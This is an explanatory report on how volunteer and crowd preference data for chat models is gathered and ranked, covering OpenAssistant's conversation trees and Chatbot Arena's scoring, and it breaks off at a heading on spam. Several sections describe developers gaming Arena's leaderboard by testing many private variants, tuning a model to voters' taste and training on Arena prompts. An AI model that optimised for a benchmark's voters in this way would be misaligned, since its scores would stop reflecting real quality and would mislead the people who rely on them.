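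Voting may not be much fun in itself. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GameArena*, built games that people play against a language model. In one, the model has 20 questions to guess an object the player is thinking of. In their study of 100 participants, people were more satisfied with the games than with Chatbot Arena and more interested in taking part. But the researchers were testing their own product, and recruited participants may not resemble people who visit Arena of their own accord. Hu and colleagues also report that over 85% of game sessions produced useful data, while fewer than 5% of Arena conversations produced a meaningful vote. This comparison favors games because playing one produces data automatically, as in the ESP Game, whereas an Arena user has to stop and vote. However, the games test how well a model reasons, and a correct guess doesn't show which answer people would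 prefer.

### Rewarding people by what they add

OpenAssistant's points depend on what other volunteers think of each message. *Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding people by how much they improve the model. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. In each round, the system divides users into groups, and each group trains its own copy of the model. The copy that comes closest to a target set by an expert becomes the starting point for the next round. With four groups, everyone in the best group gets four points, everyone in the second-best three, and so on down to one.

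These points are a crude measure, since a careless user in a good group earns as much as everyone else in it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues therefore compared them with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add across every order in which the contributors could have joined. Suppose Ana alone would improve a model by 4 units, Ben alone by 2, and both together by 10. If Ana joins first, she adds 4 and Ben adds 6. If Ben joins first, he adds 2 and Ana adds 8. Averaging the two orders gives Ana a value of 6 and Ben a value of 4. With many contributors, the number of possible orders becomes enormous, so a substitute that needs less computation would be useful.

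The researchers tested the points in a simulation without live participants or a language model. They represented each user by their film genre tastes, drawn from the MovieLens ratings dataset, and made one randomly chosen user the expert. Over 100 rounds, the points tracked estimated Shapley values fairly well in small groups of users, especially when the system mixed the groups at random so that nobody stayed with strong or weak partners. The match worsened as the number of users rose from 10 to 100. OpenAssistant, by comparison, had more than 13,500 volunteers.

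The simulated users were also all honest, and their willingness to contribute can't change. The simulation therefore tests whether the points are fair, not whether they would motivate anyone or crowd out other motives. Sotiropoulos and colleagues plan trials with people and acknowledge that the scheme may weaken the incentive to contribute in larger groups.

A more basic problem is that the scheme measures contribution by distance from the expert's target. Someone who likes documentaries earns little if the expert likes musicals, however carefully they answer. The simulation also gives users with more points more influence over their group's model, so people who share the expert's taste get more of both. Like Galaxy Zoo's weighting, the scheme suits questions with a right answer better than questions of taste.

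## How OpenAssistant turned volunteer work into a dataset

OpenAssistant's volunteers judged one another's work, whereas Crowd-SFT depends on an expert's target. According to The Decoder, Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann founded the project, with a team of more than 20 developers, data and security experts, and moderators. Kilcher's YouTube videos about AI had a large following. LAION had compiled the image datasets that, Hahn notes in *OpenAssistant*, helped make the image generator Stable Diffusion possible.

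LAION wanted to build a chat assistant that could run on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Training it required good answers for a language model to imitate and comparisons between answers for a reward model. OpenAssistant's volunteers supplied both in the same conversations, the earliest of which dates from 16 January 2023.

### From one prompt to a finished tree

OpenAssistant stores its conversations as trees, each beginning with one prompt. A message can have more than one reply, and each reply can have replies of its own. Messages alternate between a prompter and an assistant, and volunteers wrote for both roles. Any path from the first prompt to a later message reads as a single conversation.

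The documentation of the final dataset, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, includes a tree that begins "Why can't we divide by 0?" Two assistant replies explain why in different ways. Below one of them, a prompter complains that math is confusing and brings up irrational numbers, and an assistant explains them.

Kilcher and colleagues published the settings that controlled how trees grew, but they changed those settings during collection, so this tree may have grown under different ones. Under the published settings, it would have gone through these steps.

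1. A volunteer writes the prompt, and the lottery decides whether it continues. While 100 trees are active, the site hands out no new prompt-writing tasks, which steers people toward trees that still need work.
2. Three volunteers review the prompt. They say whether it is spam or breaks the guidelines, and rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on five-point scales. The prompt needs a score of 0.6 to continue. Kilcher and colleagues don't define this score, but if it is the share of reviewers who accept the prompt, two out of three are enough. If the prompt fails, the tree ends before anyone has spent time on a reply.
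3. Volunteers write assistant replies, at most two for each prompt. If more than 25 people skip the prompt instead of answering it, the site halts the tree.
4. Three volunteers review each reply, again with a threshold of 0.6.
5. Someone playing the prompter responds to each assistant reply, and others answer these follow-ups, until the tree reaches its goal of nine messages.
6. Volunteers rank the competing assistant replies until each reply has appeared in three rankings. They can also mark all the replies as factually wrong, which a ranking alone could not record.
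7. The site merges the rankings. The tree is complete once it has all its messages and moderation has finished.

A full conversation tree has nine messages: an opening prompt, two replies, one follow-up to each reply and two replies to each follow-up. Building it takes 45 tasks, made up of nine writing tasks, 27 reviews and nine rankings, with three rankings for each of the three pairs of assistant replies. This work yields six answers for a model to imitate but only three comparisons for training a reward model.

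An InstructGPT labeler could produce 36 comparisons with a single ranking. OpenAssistant's rankings produced fewer, mostly because volunteers wrote the replies. Each reply needed one volunteer to write it and three more to check it, while OpenAI's model could generate as many answers as the labelers had time to rank.

### Tasks for people who may not come back

On OpenAssistant's site, volunteers contribute one step of a conversation at a time. Someone can write a single reply about dividing by zero and never return, and other people can still review it, rank it and continue the conversation. Kilcher and colleagues chose this design to lose less data when volunteers leave. If each volunteer had to write a whole conversation, anyone who lost interest halfway would leave a fragment. The design also fits Benkler's conditions for peer production.

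The 13,500 volunteers completed about 625,000 tasks, an average of 46 each, which is roughly the work in one full conversation tree. A small number of very active people did a large share, so most volunteers must have done far fewer than 46. If the project had accepted only finished conversations, it would probably have lost most of the work of these less active volunteers.

Volunteers can choose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, favoring the types currently needed for the conversation trees. A volunteer can have no more than eight unfinished tasks from the past five minutes, a limit that presumably stops people from opening many tasks and abandoning them.

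A drawback of this design is that different people write the question, the answers and the follow-up. The person who brings up irrational numbers may not be the one who asked about dividing by zero, and may not have been confused by the explanation. The person who asked the question also doesn't decide which answer helped. OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly judge answers to other people's prompts, whereas Arena's voters judge answers to their own.

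The guidelines partly make up for this by describing what volunteers should look for. For example, volunteers are instructed to rank a reply that admits to not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. They are also asked to keep a consistent style and tone, which is harder when several people write the assistant's side of one conversation.

### Merging rankings with Tideman's method

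Volunteers who rank the same replies often disagree, so OpenAssistant combines their rankings into a single order for the dataset. It uses a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. The method compares the replies two at a time and gives priority to the largest majorities.

Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies from best to worst. Four choose the order A, B, C; three choose B, C, A; and two choose C, A, B. Six volunteers then prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so no order can satisfy all three.

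| Majority | Votes | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 to 2 | Locks it in |
| A over B | 6 to 3 | Locks it in |
| C over A | 5 to 4 | Skips it, because it would close the cycle |

The resulting order is A, B, C, even though five of the nine people preferred C to A. The final ranking goes against this majority because it is the smallest of the majorities.

If the organizers had averaged the positions instead, A and B would have tied at about 1.9 each. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 27 pairwise choices would also have given them equal scores, because each won ten and lost eight. Ranked pairs puts A ahead because six of the nine people preferred A to B.

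The published settings allow at most two assistant replies per message, so there is only one pair to compare. No cycle can form, and the majority of three volunteers decides the order. The ranked pairs method could make a difference only where a message had three or more replies, which the site may have allowed under earlier settings.

Merging the rankings before training also discards information about how much people disagreed. OpenAssistant's reward model learns from the merged order, using the same type of loss function as InstructGPT's. If two volunteers prefer reply A and one prefers B, the model learns only that A is better, as it would from a unanimous vote. If the three judgments were used separately, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model would score A higher than B by ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives B a one-in-three chance of being preferred. The merged comparison contains no vote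 for B, so training on it alone keeps pushing the scores apart. Kilcher and colleagues could limit this with an optional penalty that kept the scores from drifting too far.

The released records give each reply one merged rank and each label one averaged value, so people who download the dataset can't recover the individual judgments. In the documentation's example, a reply has a quality score of 0.416 from three reviews, which could be the average of three moderate ratings or of one top rating and two low ones. Researchers therefore can't test other ways of combining the judgments, although they did this with Phrase Detectives.

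### How much of the work became usable data

The team released its data and models on 15 April 2023, three months after the first messages. Kilcher (2023), in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, advertised "over 600k human-generated data points". This figure probably counts tasks, most of which were reviews and rankings. The dataset contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which people wrote 152,867 and language models wrote 8,576. Volunteers also supplied 461,292 quality ratings. If each human message took one task, about three quarters of all tasks involved judging messages rather than writing them.

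The messages belonged to 66,497 trees, but only 10,968, about one in six, were complete. Most of the others were single prompts waiting in the lottery. The number of incomplete trees overstates the waste, because the complete trees contained 92,365 messages, or 57% of the total. Complete trees averaged 8.4 messages, close to the goal of nine.

The published settings stop new prompts in a language once 1,000 are waiting. In 35 languages, that would allow only about 35,000 waiting prompts, but the dataset had 52,159, so the organizers must have added or tightened the limit after many of the prompts had come in. Applying it earlier might have led volunteers to spend more time on replies and rankings, though some might have left if they could not do the task they liked.

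### The models trained on the data

Kilcher and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach language models from three families (Pythia, Falcon and Meta's LLaMA) to imitate the assistant's side of the conversations. They then trained one LLaMA model further with RLHF, using a reward model trained on the volunteers' rankings. Hahn reports that the project initially held back its LLaMA-based models because of licensing problems.

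| Model | Language tests | Elo score | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 12B, original | 60.33 | – | – | – |
| Pythia 12B, fine-tuned | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 40B, original | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked conversations only | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, mixed with other datasets | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
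| LLaMA 65B, original | 67.24 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA 30B, fine-tuned | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, with RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The language tests are seven standard sets of questions on reading and common sense. For the Elo score, other language models compare the answers, and a formula from chess turns the results into ratings. OpenAI Evals is a varied collection of tests, and HumanEval consists of programming problems.

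Kilcher and colleagues write that models trained on their data consistently beat the originals, but in their results Pythia scored 0.05 points lower after fine-tuning, which is practically no change. Falcon improved by about two points. The fine-tuned LLaMA model beat an original model more than twice its size, but by less than a point. The original models have no scores on the other three measures, which require a model that follows instructions, so readers can't tell from the table how much more helpful the training made them.

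The Falcon results also depend heavily on the measure. The version trained only on top-ranked conversations had a higher Elo score than GPT-3.5-turbo but scored 0.09 on the programming problems, where GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.72. Mixing in other datasets lowered the Elo score and raised the other three scores. OpenAssistant's conversations made up only about a third of the examples in that mixture, so the mixed version's results are weaker evidence about the volunteers' work. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that automatic tests may be unsuitable for judging such models, or that different data produces different abilities.

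Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF did not give them the uniform, significant gains that OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT. It raised the LLaMA model's Elo score by 89 points, enough to win about 63% of comparisons with the version without RLHF. But the model's score on OpenAI Evals barely changed, and its programming score fell from 0.20 to 0.15.

The OpenAssistant team thinks the data is at least partly responsible. OpenAI's labelers ranked answers written by its own model, while OpenAssistant's reward model learned from rankings of replies written by people. During RLHF, however, a reward model has to score the assistant's answers. Suppose volunteers' poor replies are often short and full of typos, while the assistant's poor replies are fluent but wrong. A reward model that has learned to penalize typos would not help much in choosing between two fluent answers. This explanation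 is plausible, but the team did not test it by training a second reward model on rankings of its own assistant's answers.

The team used rankings of human replies because it was already collecting them for quality control, spam filtering and selecting conversations. It planned to gather rankings of its models' answers later. The documentation's example of a message is a story by an early OpenAssistant model that volunteers reviewed and ranked first, so the final dataset contains at least one ranked model answer. This example doesn't show whether the project ever collected many.

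The abstract of the first preprint, from April 2023, reported a preference study in which OpenAssistant's replies won 48.3% of the time and those of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, won 51.7%. The published abstract leaves this out and says only that the trained models improve on their base models. The later wording is safer, because GPT-3.5-turbo was far ahead on both OpenAI Evals and HumanEval, a programming test. People can still like two models' replies almost equally when one model is much better at programming, if the prompts are easy enough for both.

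Kilcher and colleagues also gave one of their models political orientation tests and found its answers more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, though they call these results very preliminary. They recommend their models only for academic research because of possible unsafe behavior and biases.

### Why the project closed

Publicity brought in many of OpenAssistant's volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues found that surges of new contributors coincided with YouTube videos about the project, and they attribute the large number of Spanish messages to promotion by well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community. After the April release, LAION reported that YouTube was full of OpenAssistant videos and that its servers could barely handle the demand.

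Contributions fell sharply after the April release. The project had collected 161,443 messages by then, or about 54,000 a month. By early November the total was 208,584, so volunteers had added only about 7,000 a month since the release. Some of the April visitors probably came to chat with the new assistant rather than to help build the dataset.

Kilcher announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023. Willison reports in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the team considered the project a success because other developers had used its data to train their models, but could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderation teams. A notice in the project's code repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *Open-Assistant* reproduces, also describes the work as completed and thanks contributors.

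Others close to the project put more weight on the shortage of people. A GitHub post of 28 October, whose author's role is unclear, says that many contributors had lost interest and left after doing a lot of work. It adds that the project could have continued but had achieved its main goals and could now serve as a template for others.

Some supporters were angry. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita blamed poor leadership. She argued that the organizers had promised a revolution and then stopped explaining what was happening, and that better communication would have brought money and support. Andrew Maguire, a co-author of the paper, replied that such projects are hard and expensive to fund and that the people running this one were volunteers with jobs. Another team member wrote that all the founders had other obligations and that too few qualified volunteers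 wanted to contribute or take over management.

These explanations are compatible, since poor communication can drive volunteers away and organizers with full-time jobs have little time to communicate. The fall in contributions supports the claim that people were leaving but doesn't show why. JuliaBonita offers no evidence that more frequent updates would have brought in enough money, and the organizers give no figures for the project's cost in their replies.

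The single-step design protected the data when volunteers left, but the project still depended on its organizers. Almost anyone can review a reply in a few minutes, while running servers, supervising moderators and deciding when to change the settings require people who stay. OpenAssistant's software automated much of the process of combining contributions, but people still had to maintain it and handle the cases it could not settle.

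The chat service was especially vulnerable because it needed powerful computers for as long as people used it. Redmond AI had donated computing power for training the models, and Stability AI and Hugging Face had donated it for running them. One commenter in the GitHub discussion pointed out that people without an expensive graphics card depended on someone else's servers, even if the software was open. The dataset had no such running costs, and anyone could keep a copy.

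### The final release

Köpf set up the public repository for the final dataset, OASST2, on 24 December 2023, two months after the closing video (OpenAssistant, *oasst2*, 2023). The dataset includes data up to 5 November and is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

| | April 2023 release | OASST2 |
|---|---|---|
| All trees | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| All messages | 161,443 | 208,584 |
| Complete trees | 10,968 | 13,854 |
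| Messages in complete trees | 92,365 | 135,174 |
| Trees waiting in the prompt lottery | 52,159 | 44,550 |

The number of complete trees rose by about a quarter, and the number of messages in them by almost half. Fewer prompts were waiting at the end than in April, so volunteers had also worked through part of the backlog. Of the other unfinished trees in OASST2, 4,319 were still in prompt review, 3,102 were growing, and 20 were waiting for rankings. A moderator or an automatic rule had stopped another 3,089, and 1,708 had stopped because their messages were poor.

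The complete trees cover 28 languages very unevenly. English accounts for 48% of their messages and Spanish for 21%, followed by Russian and Chinese. There are 295 messages in Esperanto but only 80 in Arabic, and Swedish and Bengali have one each. A developer could train and test an English or Spanish assistant on this data, but many of the other languages have too few messages for that.

OASST2 comes in several files. One holds the complete trees, which the documentation recommends for fine-tuning and for training reward models. The documentation describes this file as free of spam and deleted messages, but its statistics show 4,376 deleted messages there, so the deletion marks are worth checking. Another file holds all 70,642 trees. A third contains the 19,296 messages that volunteers or moderators rejected, so researchers can study what the project filtered out, which is rarely possible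 with commercial data.

The team member who answered JuliaBonita invited anyone who wanted to revive OpenAssistant to get in touch. Volunteers also contributed to other open datasets for assistants, such as Aya, which the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, released in February 2024. About 3,000 people around the world wrote and edited its prompts and answers in 65 languages. Aya covers many more languages than OASST2's complete trees, but it consists of prompts with single answers instead of ranked alternatives. Developers can use it to teach a model by example, but it lacks the comparisons they need to train a reward model.

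## How votes on Arena become rankings and training data

Arena still collects comparisons three years after OpenAssistant closed, because its users come to use the models and vote while they are there. In June 2026, its chief executive Angelopoulos reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors in the post *$100M in eight months*. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. In April 2025, LMArena had reported just over three million votes in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

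AI companies cite Arena's ranking when they release a model, and they can use Arena's conversations and votes to improve the next one. The two uses conflict because a model trained to please Arena's voters may rise in the ranking without getting better at anything else.

### From prompt to vote

Suppose a user asks Arena for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The vote then goes through these steps.

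1. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows both answers without the models' names.
2. If neither answer is clearly better, the user can continue the conversation with both models before voting.
3. After the vote, the site reveals the names and draws two new models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count toward the ranking, so comparisons between models that users picked themselves do not.
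4. Filters discard some votes. One removes conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking its name. These account for less than 4% of votes. Another keeps only a limited number of votes on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records.
5. The remaining votes enter a Bradley–Terry fit, which gives each model a score.

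Some of these votes now come from people who didn't ask for a comparison. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which users talk to a model of their choice, into comparisons between two random models. It has counted these votes since May. Users can skip the vote, but those who do vote may have come only for free access, so there is less reason to assume they care about the ranking.

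Arena found that users in the new votes favored the answer on the left and favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both biases in the Bradley–Terry fit and removes them from the scores.

### From win rates to scores

A model's plain win rate depends on its opponents, since winning 60% of votes against weak models is easier than winning 60% against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry fit takes this into account. Arena then converts the results to the Elo scale by multiplying them by 400/ln(10), or about 174, and adding a constant. On this scale the formula becomes:

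P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' Arena scores. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.575. Multiplying that by 174 converts it to a gap of about 100 points in Arena score.

| Gap in Arena score | Chance that the higher model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 11 | 51.6% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

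If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. This means far fewer votes are needed, but it assumes that one number can describe how good a model is. A tie can count as half a win for each model, which doesn't record whether the two answers were both good or both poor.

Arena originally used the Elo method, which updates ratings after every game and therefore suits players whose strength changes. *Chatbot Arena* explains that the team switched to Bradley–Terry scores because they are better statistical estimates. The choice of method can affect how models rank. In a study described in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), researchers applied four ranking methods to the same crowdsourced votes and got different results.

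Arena also shows some pairs of models more often than others. *Chatbot Arena* describes a rule that favors pairs whose result is still uncertain, so that the ranking stabilizes with fewer votes. To stop common pairs from dominating, the fit gives each vote a weight inversely proportional to how often its pair appears. If one pair appears 1,000 times and another 100 times, each vote on the rarer pair counts ten times as much. This weighting makes the scores more uncertain.

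Arena publishes this uncertainty as a confidence interval around each score. Since November 2025, it has also shown a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could have given all the models' intervals. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking code, includes an example based on votes released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1124 points, and its interval overlapped with no other. Its lead of 26 points means it would win only about 54% of votes against the runner-up. xAI's Grok 4 came third with 1093 points, but its interval ran from 1078 to 1108, and its true rank among the ten models listed could have been anywhere from second to eighth.

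### Style control

LMSYS, the research group that first ran the site, asked in *Does style matter?* (2024) why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. The researchers suspected voters were rewarding long answers with plenty of headings, lists and bold text. When they controlled for length and formatting, the ranking changed.

Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length alone, it looks like this:

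P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A − b × d))

Here d is the difference in length between A's answer and B's, and b is the effect of length on votes. The fit estimates b and the models' scores together from all the votes. It can separate the effect of length from a model's score because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. Each kind of formatting gets its own term.

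Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of votes but usually writes longer answers, and would win only 55% if the answers were equally long. The ordinary ranking puts A 100 points ahead, while the style-controlled ranking puts it about 35 points ahead and counts the other 65 as an effect of length.

This correction can remove too much. An answer about a boiler may be longer because it mentions the landlord's legal duties, and a voter may choose it because it includes them. Style control would then count part of the answer's quality as style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone, with tone measured on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better. An experiment that showed people the same content in different styles would separate style from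 quality more reliably.

The effect of style also varies by task. It was different for web search, so in August 2025 Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit the default for its web search leaderboard. Style control adjusts the scores but not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on Arena's raw votes will train it to favor longer answers, as the voters do, unless the developer makes a similar correction.

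### How votes leave the leaderboard

Some of Arena's data is public. LMSYS (2024) promised in its policy to release 20% of the votes periodically, along with the prompts, the answers and the names of the listed models. It held back the rest so that developers could not train their models to do well on the site. Arena now promises only to release portions of its data from time to time. The July 2025 release contained about 140,000 comparisons, which is a large preference dataset but less than 0.2% of the 82 million votes.

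Developers can also get data privately. Under the 2024 policy, a developer who wanted to improve a model could ask for early access to comparisons that included the model's answers, as long as those comparisons were part of the 20% due for release. For an unreleased model, the developer received the score and up to 20% of the votes. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which contains Arena's current rules, sets no percentage and states that Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models to help developers improve them.

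A third route needs no sharing agreement. Many companies run their models on their own servers, so they directly receive every prompt that Arena sends to those models. Each company has the prompt and its own model's answer, but not the competing answer or the vote. These records show what Arena's users ask, but they aren't preference data.

Arena also uses the votes in its own products. In February 2026, it released Max, which uses more than five million votes to send each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well. AutoEval followed on 30 July, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. It gives new models a score within an hour, before enough people have voted. AutoEval takes a real prompt and an answer to it from the site, has the new model answer the same prompt, and scores both answers with a reward model trained on millions of votes. It then converts the difference between the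 two scores into an estimated vote.

Arena tested AutoEval on models released after the reward model's training data ended in April 2026. By Arena's own figures, AutoEval's ranking correlated with the human ranking at more than 0.98, and it picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points. Arena also notes that people's preferences change, so the reward model has to keep learning from new votes. Arena presents the model as a tool for ranking, but a developer could use a reward model like this for RLHF, training an assistant on Arena's votes.

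Outsiders can't tell how much Arena data has gone into commercial assistants. LMArena, which operates Arena, told its users that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which ones companies release. Better public evidence comes from a Meta model tuned to voters' taste and from an experiment by researchers at Cohere.

### The Llama 4 case

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Arena's leaderboard listed one called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which differed from the Maverick model that people could download. The site's operator said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had customized the experimental version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer.

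The operator published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves. It also added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules. In the July 2025 data, the experimental version still ranked ninth, with 1067 points before style control.

The case shows that Meta thought it worthwhile to tune a separate model for Arena's voters. It does not establish that Meta trained on their votes, since Meta could have used its own annotators' choices, or made many variants and kept the one that voters liked best.

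### Private testing

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favored a few large companies. Many of the authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and others at universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT. They analyzed records of about two million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 random comparisons from the site and recorded the models' replies about their identity.

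"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. No academic laboratory had any. A company could test many variants at once, see their scores and publish only the best.

This can raise a score in two ways. Even identical models get slightly different scores by chance, so the best of many scores is probably a lucky one. The variants may also really differ, in which case the company finds out which one Arena's voters like most.

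Singh and colleagues tested the role of luck by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, and the intervals of the two 32B versions also overlap. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that sees both scores can publish the one that came out higher by chance.

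The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher than a single submission. A summary in the same version of their paper still gives an increase of about 100 points from ten variants. LMArena replied that the original simulation had nothing to do with Arena's data, since the researchers had chosen the spread of scores. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes come in.

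Luck alone could plausibly produce LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points. The highest score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high on average, or somewhat less if many votes were ties. If another 3,000 votes came in after release and counted equally, this overestimate would halve.

Choosing a variant that voters really prefer gives a company an advantage that more votes do not remove. LMArena considers this advantage legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply that a company with more attempts can overtake one whose models are better on average. The size of this effect depends on how much the variants differ, and only Arena and the companies have the private scores.

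The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMArena pointed out that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules allowed anonymous testing with private results, but LMArena only later stated in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that a company could test many variants at once. It also said that every developer had the same access and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues suspect that smaller developers didn't know they could ask.

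### Unequal access to data

Companies whose models appear more often receive more of Arena's prompts. From the number of comparisons, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The developers of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and the developers of another 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

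LMArena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models and leaves out open-weight ones such as Llama. Adding the researchers' figure for open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's total. The concentration among a few companies remains under either definition.

Testing more private variants gives a company a larger share of Arena's prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it ran three variants instead of one. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. This is reasonable for a free chat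 service, but it gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This happened to about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Retiring models affects the scores because users' questions change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that is good at Russian gets no credit for the later questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. Giving rare comparisons more weight can't solve this if nobody has compared the retired model on the new questions.

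### How much training on Arena data helps

To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere language model with seven billion parameters. Each copy received the same amount of training, but the share of examples from Arena was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

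| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The Arena data therefore made the model better at Arena's kind of question without making it more knowledgeable.

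LMArena objected that the experiment could not support a claim about Arena scores because no people had voted in it. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate with Arena's at 98.6%. But a test that ranks existing models correctly can still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on similar prompts. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it measures the value of Arena's conversations, not that of a reward model built from its votes. It is good evidence that the data helps, but the gain measured by human votes could be much smaller than 112%.

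Repeated questions probably explain part of the benefit. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company that has one month's prompts already has some of the prompts its models will be tested on the next month.

Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, proposed that Arena release all its data, which would give small developers the same data as large ones. The release would also let everyone train for the leaderboard, which LMSYS had wanted to prevent by withholding 80% of the data. Dominguez-Olmedo accepted that people might then have to ask whether they care who ranks first.

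### What Arena changed

LMArena promised to label the scores of privately tested models as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule that took effect in September 2025 covers every model that Arena tested anonymously before release. It marks a model's score as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number.

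Arena also tightened the rules after the Llama 4 case. A company that wants a score before its model is publicly available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test or withhold the score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

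Arena did not adopt the two main proposals on private testing, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a company can test, for example to three at a time. Companies may still test several variants, if Arena has the capacity, and withdraw any of them before release. At least one model in every comparison must be public, and at least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

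The rules on how often each model appears have changed less. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allowed Arena to show new and leading models more often. The current version no longer mentions new or leading models, but permits adjustments for "overall user experience". Arena argues that its weighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears, but the weighting does not change how many prompts each company receives.

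## Keeping out spam, pasted AI text and coordinated voting

The companies that tested many private variants on Arena were following its rules, but open projects also attract people who break the rules by posting abuse, passing off a chatbot's text as their own, or voting dishonestly to move a model up or down the ranking. A company that hires annotators can screen them before they start, but a project that anyone can join has to find most bad contributions after they arrive.

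### Spam and abuse on OpenAssistant

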